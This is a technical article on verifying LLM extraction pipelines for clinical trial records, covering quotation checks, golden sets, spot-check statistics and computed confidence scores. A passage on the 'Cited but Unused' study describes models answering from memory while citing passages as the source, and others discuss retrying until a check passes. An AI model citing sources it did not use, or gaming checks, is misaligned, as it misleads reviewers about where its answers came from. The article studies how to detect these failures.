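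A database of plants, fish and exotic pets shows how much these checks add to a schema. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes how the pipeline handled 10.8 million possible entries. The model left 37.5% blank. The check on permitted fields and values rejected 0.09%, and the search for each quotation in its source rejected 9.46%, about a hundred times as many. Only entries with exact quotations should have reached the database, but a later audit found only 90.1% of the stored quotations in their sources. Developers should therefore repeat the quotation check on stored entries.

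### Does the quotation support the value?

A genuine quotation can accompany a wrong value. Suppose the model quotes "participants received 20 mg daily" from a sentence about the comparison drug. The words, the page and the number all match the source, but the dose belongs to the wrong drug. A person or a second model has to judge whether the quotation establishes the value. A strict judge would reject this one because it doesn't name the drug.

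Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested both steps on abstracts from 200 cancer trials. Three models had to label each trial by whether it admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither, and support the label with a quotation. Other model calls then saw only the label and the quotation and judged whether one supported the other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and required a quotation from medical guidelines for every claim. The results show a wide gap between quoting accurately and quoting enough:

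| Study | Quotations that occur in the source | Quoted claims with full support |
|---|---|---|
| Windisch and colleagues | 97–99% | 48–79% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 66–100% | 34–79% |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | 93–100% | – |
| Rogic and colleagues | Over 98% (normalised) | – |

The support figures come from language models acting as judges, so they are less certain than the string matches. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with those of two authors on 70 cases and found close agreement. Windisch and colleagues made no such comparison, and their three judges' acceptance rates for the same Gemini outputs ranged from 48% to 59%.

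In Windisch and colleagues' study, string matching barely helped separate right labels from wrong ones. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which weights each category equally. Keeping only labels with exact quotations changed Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.777 to 0.774, while keeping only those that a judge considered supported raised it to between 0.856 and 0.917. Gemini 3 Flash had the most accurate labels of the three models but the least support for them. Discarding the unsupported half changed its score very little, so a lack of support is a reason to check a record but doesn't prove an error.

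Many of the failures come from quoting too little. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% had full support from their quotations. One claim gave an aspirin dose for a pregnant patient and the week of pregnancy to start it, but the quotation gave only the dose and its purpose. When a judge searched the guideline sections that the model had read, the supported share rose to 85.1%. Explicitly asking for quotations that cover every point helped most models but didn't close the gap.

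The trial record should do better than these answers because each quotation has to support only one value instead of a long sentence. Wang's audit is consistent with this. In a sample of 100 entries, mostly short facts, every quotation supported its value. But Windisch and colleagues' labels were also short, and their support was poor. Support probably depends more on how much interpretation is needed to get from the quotation to the value than on length.

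Human authors make similar mistakes. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a 2015 review of quotation errors in medical papers, which found a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%. These rates are for references in published articles, so they aren't directly comparable with the models' rates, but they suggest that support checks are worth running on records made by people too.

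Requiring quotations can also affect a model's answers. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the trial labels fell from 78.5% to 72.5% when it had to quote, while the accuracy of the other two models did not change significantly. A developer therefore has to remeasure the program's accuracy after adding a quotation field.

### Provenance labels in real systems

A provenance label describes where a value came from. WikiMind, a program that uses a model to turn a person's documents into a private wiki, gives every claim one of four labels. According to its design document, *ADR-005*, a claim is "sourced" if it comes directly from the material, "inferred" if the model worked it out, "mixed" if it combines the two, and "opinion" if it is the original author's view. An article counts as sourced overall if at least 80% of its claims are.

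WikiMind's developers rejected numerical confidence scores because they considered them harder for users to interpret and for models to produce consistently. They acknowledge that the model may choose the wrong label, especially between "sourced" and "inferred". Their remedy is a quotation of under 15 words, but it is optional, so a "sourced" claim may come with nothing for the reader to look up.

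Sensible, a company that extracts data from documents, asks the model to name a specific problem instead of giving a numerical score. The company's announcement of the feature, *Confidence Signals* (2023), argued that a score would require the model to rate its own performance. The signals include "multiple possible answers", "ambiguous query" and "inferred answer". The last applies, for example, when an invoice lists subtotals of $15 and $30 and the model returns a total of $45. Sensible's documentation, *Qualifying LLM accuracy*, warns that models can report these signals inaccurately.

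A named problem gives a reviewer more to act on than a confidence score of 0.7. The reviewer could fully check the problem if the model also had to list the competing answers and their pages, or the subtotals it added. One of the signals, "confident answer", is just a confidence tag.

Biomedical knowledge graphs store facts as links, for example between a drug and a disease, and the Biolink Model is a shared vocabulary for describing them. One label, the knowledge level, marks a link as an observation, a statistical association, a prediction or an assertion that something is true. Another, the agent type, records whether the link was produced by a person, a program or a person checking a program's output.

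Software can fill in the agent type without querying a model, because the program that adds a link can record which process created it. The agent type is therefore more trustworthy than a label the model generates, but it describes only the history of a fact, not whether it is true, since a person can approve a false link.

Every Cure's *Epistemic Robustness* page converts both labels into numbers and averages them over 68.27 million links, giving 0.23 for knowledge level and 0.38 for agent type. These averages may help compare regions of a graph, but no one can check 0.23 against a source. The labels also have no single natural order. According to the Biolink Model, an assertion is in one sense stronger than a prediction, but "level" can also refer to how general a statement is.

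### The objection that this is still a self-report

One objection is that the new record replaces one self-report with several. A model generates "stated" or "sourced" just as it generates a confidence rating of "high", and nothing forces the word to be true. The model also chooses the quotation, so it could recall a dose from its training, find a passage that agrees, and present that passage as the origin of the value.

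Models sometimes answer from memory and cite a source anyway. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave six open models questions with relevant passages, then replaced a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked again. A model that still gave the original value, instead of the false one now in the passages, had relied on memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model, and the rate was higher when the false date was further from the true one. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as for their other claims.

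Abbas and colleagues then tried a standard support checker, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It was no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gave the claims from memory higher support scores on average.

Searching the cited passage for the value would have worked better here. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so the search would have found none of the values in Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of those in the cited claims that came from the passages. In an ordinary document, the model's memory and the passage will often agree, and then the search can't show which one the model used. That seldom matters to the trial program, because its records count as right if they match the report. If memory and the report disagree, comparing the value with the quotation shows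 the conflict.

The objection is therefore correct about any label that comes with nothing to test. "Inferred" without inputs, "sourced" without a quotation and "not reported" without a search all have to be taken on trust. But the objection is wrong about the parts that can be checked, because checking whether the quoted words are in the report, whether they contain the number and whether the inputs give the result doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge.

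The choice of passage still depends on the model. If a report gives 20 mg in the abstract and 40 mg in the methods, a model that quotes the abstract passes every check on the quotation. The program can reduce this dependence by searching the report for every other dose of the same drug and showing a reviewer any that conflict.

### Hard cases

Some correct values have no single supporting passage. A trial's length may follow from a start date on page 2 and an end date on page 9, so the record should accept several quotations, each with its page number, and the calculation that joins them. Sometimes the source lacks the relevant passage. Windisch and colleagues' two annotators initially disagreed on nine trials. In seven of them, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full report showed that the trial also admitted patients with localised disease, so an accurate quotation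 from the abstract would support the wrong label.

Checks on quotations can't find what the model left out. Rogic and colleagues found that GPT-4o's list of mouse strains was wrong for 1,377 of 6,013 experiments, and in 1,286 of those it missed at least one strain. Every strain it listed could still have had an accurate quotation. A check for omissions has to start from the source, for example by listing every number in the report followed by "mg" and finding any that no field accounts for. Cross-field rules also help, because the arm sizes won't add up to the total if the model skipped an arm.

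Judgements are harder still. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools whether each article discussed the Spanish plume substantially or mentioned it only in passing. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, although nearly all their quotations were genuine. A developer can sometimes turn a judgement into a rule, for example by having the model quote the *p*-value and the threshold, and having the program compare them, instead of asking the model whether a result is "significant". Whether the trial matters to doctors is harder to reduce to a rule, so the trial record should present the answer as an opinion with its reasons.

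A forecast, such as "regulators will approve this drug by 2030", can't match anything in the report either. The record can include the event and date that will settle the forecast, but until then a reviewer can check only the facts that support it.

The source may also be wrong. One literature review written by Al Kalbani and colleagues' tools described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A quotation from one of those articles would pass every check against that article and still be wrong. Wang's database has the same weakness on a larger scale, because another language model wrote the descriptions that the program extracts facts from. Only a second source can expose such errors, which is another reason to compare a trial report with its registry entry.

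### What to do when a check fails

When a value fails a check, a program can reject it, ask the model to try again or send the record to a person. Rejection suits a large database that can tolerate gaps, although the gaps will be more common in difficult documents. Retrying makes most sense for mechanical faults, such as a quotation with one altered word. A person should review conflicts of meaning, such as a quotation about the wrong drug or arm sizes that don't add up.

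Retrying until an output passes a check is risky because it selects for any output that can pass, including plausible errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for programs that models rewrite until they pass a set of tests. If a faulty program can sometimes pass the tests, extra attempts can't remove that risk, and they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

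*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the risk. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *α*, right answers always pass, and wrong answers pass with probability *ε*. The pass rate is

$$\rho = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

and the share of passing answers that are wrong is

$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\rho}$$

If a record passes only once in *N* attempts, its pass rate is roughly 1/*N*. Substituting that value gives

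$$\Psi = \frac{\varepsilon\,(N-1)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a check accepts 5% of wrong answers and half of all attempts pass, an answer that passes has about a 5% chance of being wrong. If one attempt in ten passes, the chance is 47%. If one in twenty passes, it is 100%, because every passing answer is a wrong one that the check accepted. The program should therefore store the number of attempts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that false passes were more common on harder problems and persisted as the number of samples grew.

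Running the same check several times may not help. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a program that retries until a candidate passes *t* checks in a row. If a share *w* of the candidates are wrong, the chance of accepting a wrong one is

$$q_t = \frac{w\,E[V^t]}{(1-w)\,E[U^t] + w\,E[V^t]}$$

where *U* and *V* are the chances that a particular right or wrong candidate passes one check, and *E* is the average over candidates. Suppose half the candidates are wrong and right ones always pass. If every wrong candidate has a 5% chance of passing, a second check cuts *q* from 4.8% to 0.25%. But if 5% of the wrong candidates always pass and the rest never do, *q* stays at 4.8% however many checks the program runs. The comparison drug's dose, with its genuine quotation and plausible number, could easily be a candidate of that kind.

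When a model does the second check, it shouldn't see the conversation that produced the record. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own turn or in the user's message. Averaged over 14 open models, the rate of correct final answers was 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged code less accurately in the conversation that had produced it than in a fresh context, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.92 versus 0.99.

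A fresh conversation removes one source of bias but doesn't make the model a good checker. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if someone else had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. For *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. A review in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, which was higher than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session but not significantly better than the 27.1% for a single review there. In Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), even two fresh reviews together found only 42.7% of the errors.

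For the trial program, one retry is a sensible limit for a mechanical fault. A model told only that its quotation failed may look for a better quotation for the same wrong dose. It is safer to have the model extract the dose again in a new session that includes the report and the field definition but not the old value. If the two doses differ, the program can send both to a person, each with its quotation and page.

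## Spot checks against a golden set

A record can pass every check on its quotation, page and arithmetic and still contain the wrong dose. To find out how often that happens, people have to compare finished records with the trial reports. The records can come from the golden set, on which the developer reruns the program after every change, or from a spot check, in which people review records drawn at random from the program's live output.

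Developers often confuse golden sets with spot checks, but neither can replace the other. The reports in a golden set stay the same, so a clear change in the score means that the program has changed. This makes the set good for comparing versions, but if it contains last year's reports, it may be a poor guide to errors in this month's. A spot check estimates the current error rate on the documents users send. It is a poor way to compare versions because each version processes different reports, and an apparent improvement may only mean that the reports were easier.

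Spot checks and a golden set together help to locate a problem. If the spot-check error rate rises while the golden-set score stays the same, the incoming reports have probably changed. If the golden-set score falls and nobody has changed the prompt or the code, the supplier has probably changed the model.

### Bullets, invoices and gold questions

Spot checks come from acceptance sampling. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularized the method, and the US military first used it to test bullets in the Second World War. Testing destroyed the bullets, so the military couldn't test them all, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle. Inspectors therefore test a random sample from each lot, or batch, and accept or reject the whole lot according to the number of defects in the sample. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* applies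 the method to a company's own paperwork, such as billing records, where errors delay payment. A week's output from the trial program is also a lot.

Companies that use crowdsourcing, paying many people online for short tasks, check which workers are reliable with something similar to a golden set. They mix in a few "gold questions" whose answers they already know. *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data*, a 2007 paper on web services such as Yahoo's travel and shopping pages, argues that programs that extract product details also need human-labelled gold data, to build them and to monitor their quality.

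### Building the golden set

The reports should come from the program's real inputs, including bad scans, because a set of clean, well-organised reports would make the program look better than it is. Drawing them at random is the simplest way to get a realistic mix, but the set will contain few rare cases. If 10% of reports don't give the dose, a golden set of 200 will have about 20 of them. A program that invents a dose for all 20 could still get 90% of the dose fields right. Even if it invents none, 20 reports are too few to rule out that it invents a dose 14% of the time when the report doesn't give one.

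The developer can add more reports with missing doses, conflicting doses or unusual units, and should score them separately. Mixing them into the random part would make the overall error rate look higher than it is in live use.

Two people should then fill in every field independently, as the medical students did for Vivekanantha and colleagues, and neither should see the program's answer, because it can sway theirs. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism", and took the majority view of five people as the right answer. When people worked unaided, 40% of GPT-4's labels matched the majority's, compared with 81% to 87% when other people saw GPT-4's suggestions first, depending on how the screen presented them.

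GPT-4's average F1, a score that combines missed labels with wrongly added ones, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text, even though its output was the same in both cases. Complete agreement among the five people rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted, so high agreement is no evidence of good labels if everyone saw the same suggestions. The suggestions also didn't save time.

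The labels were subjective and the annotators weren't experts, so the effect on a clearly printed dose is probably much smaller. It could still be large for the main outcome, where a report may list several measures and more than one answer looks reasonable.

Raw agreement between two annotators can look high by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

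Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each person had assigned labels at random at their usual rates. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), which deals with generated statements that a source doesn't support, two annotators agreed on 88% of the labels for 150 examples and kappa was 0.73. This implies that *p<sub>e</sub>* was about 56%.

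A third person should settle each disagreement by rereading the report and write down the rule they used. That rule, such as whom to count as a participant, belongs in the field's definition, where the program and later annotators can use it.

Independent annotators can also miss the same thing. The hallucination study started from an existing human-labelled set and used a language model to propose errors that the earlier annotators might have overlooked. After people reviewed the proposals, the number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. A model's suggestions can therefore improve a golden set as well as bias it. For the trial program, it makes sense to finish the blind labels before comparing them with a model's answers. The person who settles a difference should see both values without knowing which came from the model.

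The golden set has to stay out of prompts and tuning. A golden report that appears in the prompt as a worked example can no longer be used to test the model. Repeated use also inflates scores, though less obviously. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 records, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will typically score about 95% by luck. The developer can avoid this by choosing a prompt on one part of the set and measuring its accuracy once on another. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools in which one model grades another's output rarely make this separation.

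### How many records to check

The error rate in a small sample can be far from the true rate. Suppose reviewers check 300 random records and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, they would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding none, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after *n* records without an error is 3/*n*.

For samples that do contain errors, a good choice is the Wilson interval. With an observed error rate *p̂* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

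$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Six errors in 200 records is a rate of 3%, and the formula gives

$$\frac{0.0396 \pm 0.0255}{1.0192}$$

or about 1.4% to 6.4%. If reviewers drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Errors found | Records checked | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
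|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| 6 | 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

The upper limit for 300 clean records is 1.3% here and not 1% because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions.

Many people use a simpler formula, *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem (averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated data. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. When a sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the program were certain to be perfect. For six errors in 200, the formula gives 0.6% to 5.4%, and both limits are too low. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson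 or Bayesian intervals for small samples. The software package described in Arawjo's paper reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

All these formulas assume independent observations, but fields from the same report aren't independent, since one bad scan can spoil several. Suppose reviewers check five fields in each of 40 reports and find six errors in the 200 fields. Treating the fields as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If three errors are in one report and three in another, a standard correction for clustering raises it to 2.1 points, about what 70 independent fields would give. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected intervals were too narrow in small samples. A developer can avoid the problem by counting whole reports as right or wrong, or by checking more reports and fewer fields in each.

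A small sample can also miss a type of error. If 2% of records confuse milligrams with micrograms, the chance that none of them appears in a random sample of 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Reviewers would need to check 149 records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Comparing two versions on a golden set takes a different calculation, because both process the same reports. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 200 records wrong and the new one gets 14 wrong. If the new version fixed six records and broke none, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time. If it fixed 16 and broke 10, the totals would be the same, but that probability would be about 33%. A developer therefore needs to keep the result for every record as well as the total. Running each version several times also helps, because a model may answer the same report differently each time.

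### Letting a model do some of the checking

Human review is expensive, so developers may want a second model to judge the records. Arawjo warns against treating that model's verdicts as human ones, even if it usually agrees with people in tests. In simulations that compared two conditions, running ordinary statistics on a model's scores produced false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

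The paper recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human sample to correct the model's estimate. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\text{estimate} = \text{model's rate, all records} + (\text{human rate} - \text{model's rate, sample})$$

Suppose the second model reviews 5,000 records and marks 5% as wrong. In a random sample of 200, it marks 4% as wrong, while people find errors in 6%. The model's rate in the sample is two percentage points too low, so adding two points to its 5% gives a corrected estimate of 7% for all 5,000. The human sample alone would have given 6%, but the model's results suggest that the sample had a slightly lower error rate than the rest.

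The correction adds precision only if the model's verdicts correlate with the human ones. Arawjo suggests a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a model below 0.2 too poor to use.

### Fields, subgroups and records that passed

An overall error rate can hide a serious weakness. If 900 of the week's 1,000 reports are digital files and 100 are scans, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten scans. The developer can instead draw 50 from each group. Suppose reviewers find one error in the digital records (2%) and eight in the scanned ones (16%). The overall rate isn't the simple average of 9%, because scans are only a tenth of the total:

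$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 16\% = 3.4\%$$

The separate figures are more useful than the overall one because they suggest sending every scan to a person. But they are less precise. Eight errors in 50 gives a Wilson interval of 8% to 29%. If a developer looks at 20 subgroups, a few will probably look unusually bad by chance, so the worst ones need a second sample before anyone acts on them.

Error rates also differ between fields. A program might copy registry numbers almost perfectly but often choose the wrong main outcome, so reviewers should record which field was wrong. For the dose, they should distinguish a wrong value, a missing one and an invented one, because each needs a different fix.

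Records that passed every automatic check need their own sample. Reviewers normally see only the records that failed one, so an error that no check can detect stays in the database unnoticed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 records pass. Reviewers read the other 100 and correct 30 errors. They then check 200 of the 900 at random and find four errors, or 2%. That suggests about 18 errors among the 900, with a plausible range of 7 to 45.

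*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to look for wrong labels in published benchmarks. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Even a filter this good can miss many problems. If it flagged 50 items in 1,000, about 41 of the problems would be among the flagged items and 29 among the rest.

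### When the trusted answers are wrong

Every figure so far depends on the golden labels being right. Recent audits have found that public benchmarks often contain wrong labels, even benchmarks that thousands of researchers have used. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the images fit none of the permitted labels. Errors were 1.7 to 5.8 times as frequent in benchmarks derived from ImageNet. Land and Bikel describe the same problem in language benchmarks, where errors in earlier datasets carry over unnoticed into later ones.

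*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items it checked from two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Leading models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher when graded against the corrected answers. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), reviewers of Icelandic tests judged only 20% of the items in one machine-translated set to be sound. Sets that people had written, translated or verified were clearly better.

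*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports the audit closest to the trial program. It covered public benchmarks for structured output and found that many apparent model errors were mistakes in the answer key. Every benchmark in the audit had a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent reference answers.

Label errors matter more as programs improve. Suppose the trial program gets 3% of records wrong, the golden set gets 4% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The program will disagree with the golden set on about 7% of records, and the golden set will be wrong in more than half of those cases. The developer would estimate the program's error rate at more than twice its true value, and might reject a better version because it didn't reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

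Checking labels only where they disagree with the program's answer biases the result. Those corrections can only raise the score, by turning apparent errors into successes, and a label that is wrong in the same way as the program's answer is never reviewed. Annotators should therefore also re-check a random sample of the records where the program and the label agree. After any correction, the developer has to score older versions of the program again to keep the comparison fair.

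### When reviewers miss errors

Spot checks depend on reviewers noticing errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this with a task much like data extraction. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a value described as the AI's answer, and asked whether the value was correct. They had written the answers by hand to control the errors.

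People caught 82% of errors in the digits themselves, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the value was in the table but belonged to another year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the written definitions. In the trial program, recording the comparison drug's dose by mistake is similar to using a value from the wrong year. Entering the number of people who joined the trial in a field meant for the number analysed is similar to an error against the definitions.

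Some of these misses reflect difficulty more than trust in the AI. For one table the suggested value was correct, but only 21% of people recognised that, because the definitions were hard to apply. The experiment had no group that read the tables without a suggestion, so we can't tell how many errors people missed because of the suggestions. Better evidence of deference is that people with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptics did, although they all saw the same tables.

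Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer values than the others did. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse. This is still a problem for a spot check, because both changes lower the measured error rate. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

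If reviewers catch a share *s* of the errors and raise no false alarms, the true error rate is roughly the measured rate divided by *s*. Six errors found in 200 records would mean a true rate of about 3.9% if reviewers catch 77% of errors, and 9.7% if they catch 31%. The second figure is well above the Wilson interval of 1.4% to 6.4%, which accounts for sampling variation but not for errors that reviewers miss.

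A developer can estimate the detection rate by adapting gold questions, putting records with known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch every misplaced decimal point may still miss the wrong drug. It also helps if reviewers type in the dose from the report before they see the program's answer. Accepting and rejecting the answer then take the same effort, and reviewers have no suggestion to rely on. This is slower than glancing at a highlighted quotation, but a spot check covers far fewer records than routine review.

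### When the program or the documents change

An error rate describes one program and one stream of documents at one time. A supplier may update a model under the same name, so the developer should request a fixed version if available, store its identifier with every record and rerun the golden set on a schedule. The documents can also change without notice, for example when a new client sends older reports.

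Small weekly samples detect such changes slowly. Suppose the usual error rate is 3%, reviewers check 50 records a week, and the developer investigates after four or more errors. That will cause a false alarm in about 6% of weeks. If the error rate doubles to 6%, the check will detect it in only about 35% of weeks. Pooling four weeks and investigating after 11 or more errors in 200 records detects the doubling 66% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 4%, but by then the database already contains a month of worse records. A developer who needs to react faster has to check more records each week or concentrate on the documents most likely to have changed.

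The golden set also becomes less like the live documents over time. Adding some recent spot-checked reports every few months, with fresh blind labels, keeps it current. The developer should keep the original reports as a separate group, because only an unchanged group allows a fair comparison with last year's version.

### Showing people the measured accuracy

Once a developer has measured error rates, showing an overall figure to the people who use the records may do little good. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants saw the AI's answers but still got only 49.8% of the questions right, so they must have rejected many of the correct ones. The more confident people were before seeing the AI's answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one.

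Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared a model's overall accuracy with more specific figures. Their 272 participants saw census data about 40 Californians, such as age, occupation and education, and guessed whether each earned more than $80,000. Four groups also saw the predictions of a model that was right on 32 of the 40. The first was told nothing else about the model, and the second learned that it was 80% accurate. The third saw the model's confidence in each prediction, computed from the votes inside the model. The fourth saw the overall accuracy and the model's accuracy on similar people, which the researchers calculated by grouping past cases.

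| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the model. This is modest support for showing measured accuracy on similar cases. The gap between 81.5% and 79.6% is about the size of its standard error, so the study doesn't establish that showing the similar-case figure works better than showing the overall one. The researchers also recruited the group without the model separately and didn't assign people to it at random. A participant who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%.

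The more specific figures also did harm in some cases. The model was wrong about eight people, and the researchers had chosen these cases so that the specific figures were misleadingly high for four and suitably low for the other four. Participants who saw a low figure were less likely to follow the wrong prediction than those who saw the prediction alone. But when the figure was high, the odds of following the wrong prediction were 2.8 times as high for participants who saw the model's confidence as for those who saw the prediction alone, and 1.9 times as high for those who saw the model's accuracy on similar cases.

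*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by four of the same researchers and a colleague, recommends similar-case accuracy to doctors and describes it as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that description. In those cases, people who saw the similar-case figure resisted the wrong predictions better than people who saw the confidence score, but not significantly better, and people who saw neither figure resisted them best.

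The trial program could show a similar figure beside each dose, such as "wrong in 8 of 50 scanned reports". Unlike a confidence tag, this figure comes from errors people counted, and anyone can check it against the golden set. But it is the same for every scanned report, so it can't show which doses are wrong, and a low error rate for digital files could lead users to accept the few wrong doses in them. The people who do the spot checks shouldn't see the figure, because a reviewer who expects a record to be right may look less carefully.

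## Confidence scores computed outside the model's self-report

To show a team which records to review first, the trial program needs a number that varies between records. It can compute a score from evidence such as token probabilities, agreement between runs or a second model's review, instead of asking the model how sure it is. Computed scores usually rank records better than confidence tags do, but every kind of evidence misses some errors, and the team can't treat a score as a probability until they have compared the scores with checked records.

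### What a program can measure for each field

Token probability is the easiest evidence to get because it comes with the output, although some suppliers hide it. It can be high even when a dose is wrong, and its relation to accuracy varies with the type of document. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, found that GPT-4.1's token probabilities understated its accuracy on most sections of US drug labels and overstated it on chest X-ray reports.

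A program can also extract the dose five times and count how often the most common value appears. Like the consistency signal that Yax and colleagues studied, this misses any mistake the model makes every time. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested five-run agreement on invoices and order forms. The agreement score had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.73, about the same as the confidence tag from a single run.

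Running a different model can reveal errors that only one model makes, but not errors the models share. A second model can also review the finished record and notice a real value in the wrong field. But it may misread the page in the same way as the first, and in Song's experiments even fresh reviews missed most planted errors.

Reviewers trained on labelled examples can do much better. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) trained a small model to judge each field in the outputs of six language models and choose which value to keep. This raised the F1 from 0.745 for the best single model to 0.890, close to the 0.896 that perfect choices would have given. The training used 248,964 labelled examples of camera settings extracted from text, and few teams have that many.

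Location is useful because business forms often reuse the same layout. The OCBC system finds the label nearest to a value, measures the distance between them, and compares it with where that field appeared on similar pages. It also checks whether the value occurs on the page, and whether it occurs more than once. Combined with legibility, format rules and a second model's answer, this evidence raised AUROC to between 0.91 and 0.99. With errors limited to 10% of accepted fields, the system could accept 49% to 72% of fields without review, compared with at most 7% using the model's own signals. Exact position would help less in trial reports because they are mostly prose, and the comparison drug's dose is often in the same table row as the correct one.

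### Agreement on wrong answers

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) audited agreement as a confidence signal. The audit used 265,000 answers, which 53 students on a graduate course collected by asking a model each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition.

Answers with more agreement were right more often, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA. In 77% of cases it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, but 48% of those answers were wrong, only about four points below its overall error rate of 52%. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Its error rate was 48% overall and 36% when agreement was strong.

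A smaller check on Claude models, with ten answers per question, gave similar results. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

These were exam questions written to be hard, and a few had doubtful answer keys. Some of the agreement also came from position bias. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini still chose D less often than it should have. Extraction is easier, so agreement on a dose probably deserves more trust than agreement on a GPQA answer. But the low AUROCs in the OCBC tests suggest that models often repeat the same error when extracting from documents too.

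Different models also share errors. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 both failed on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model picked each wrong option.

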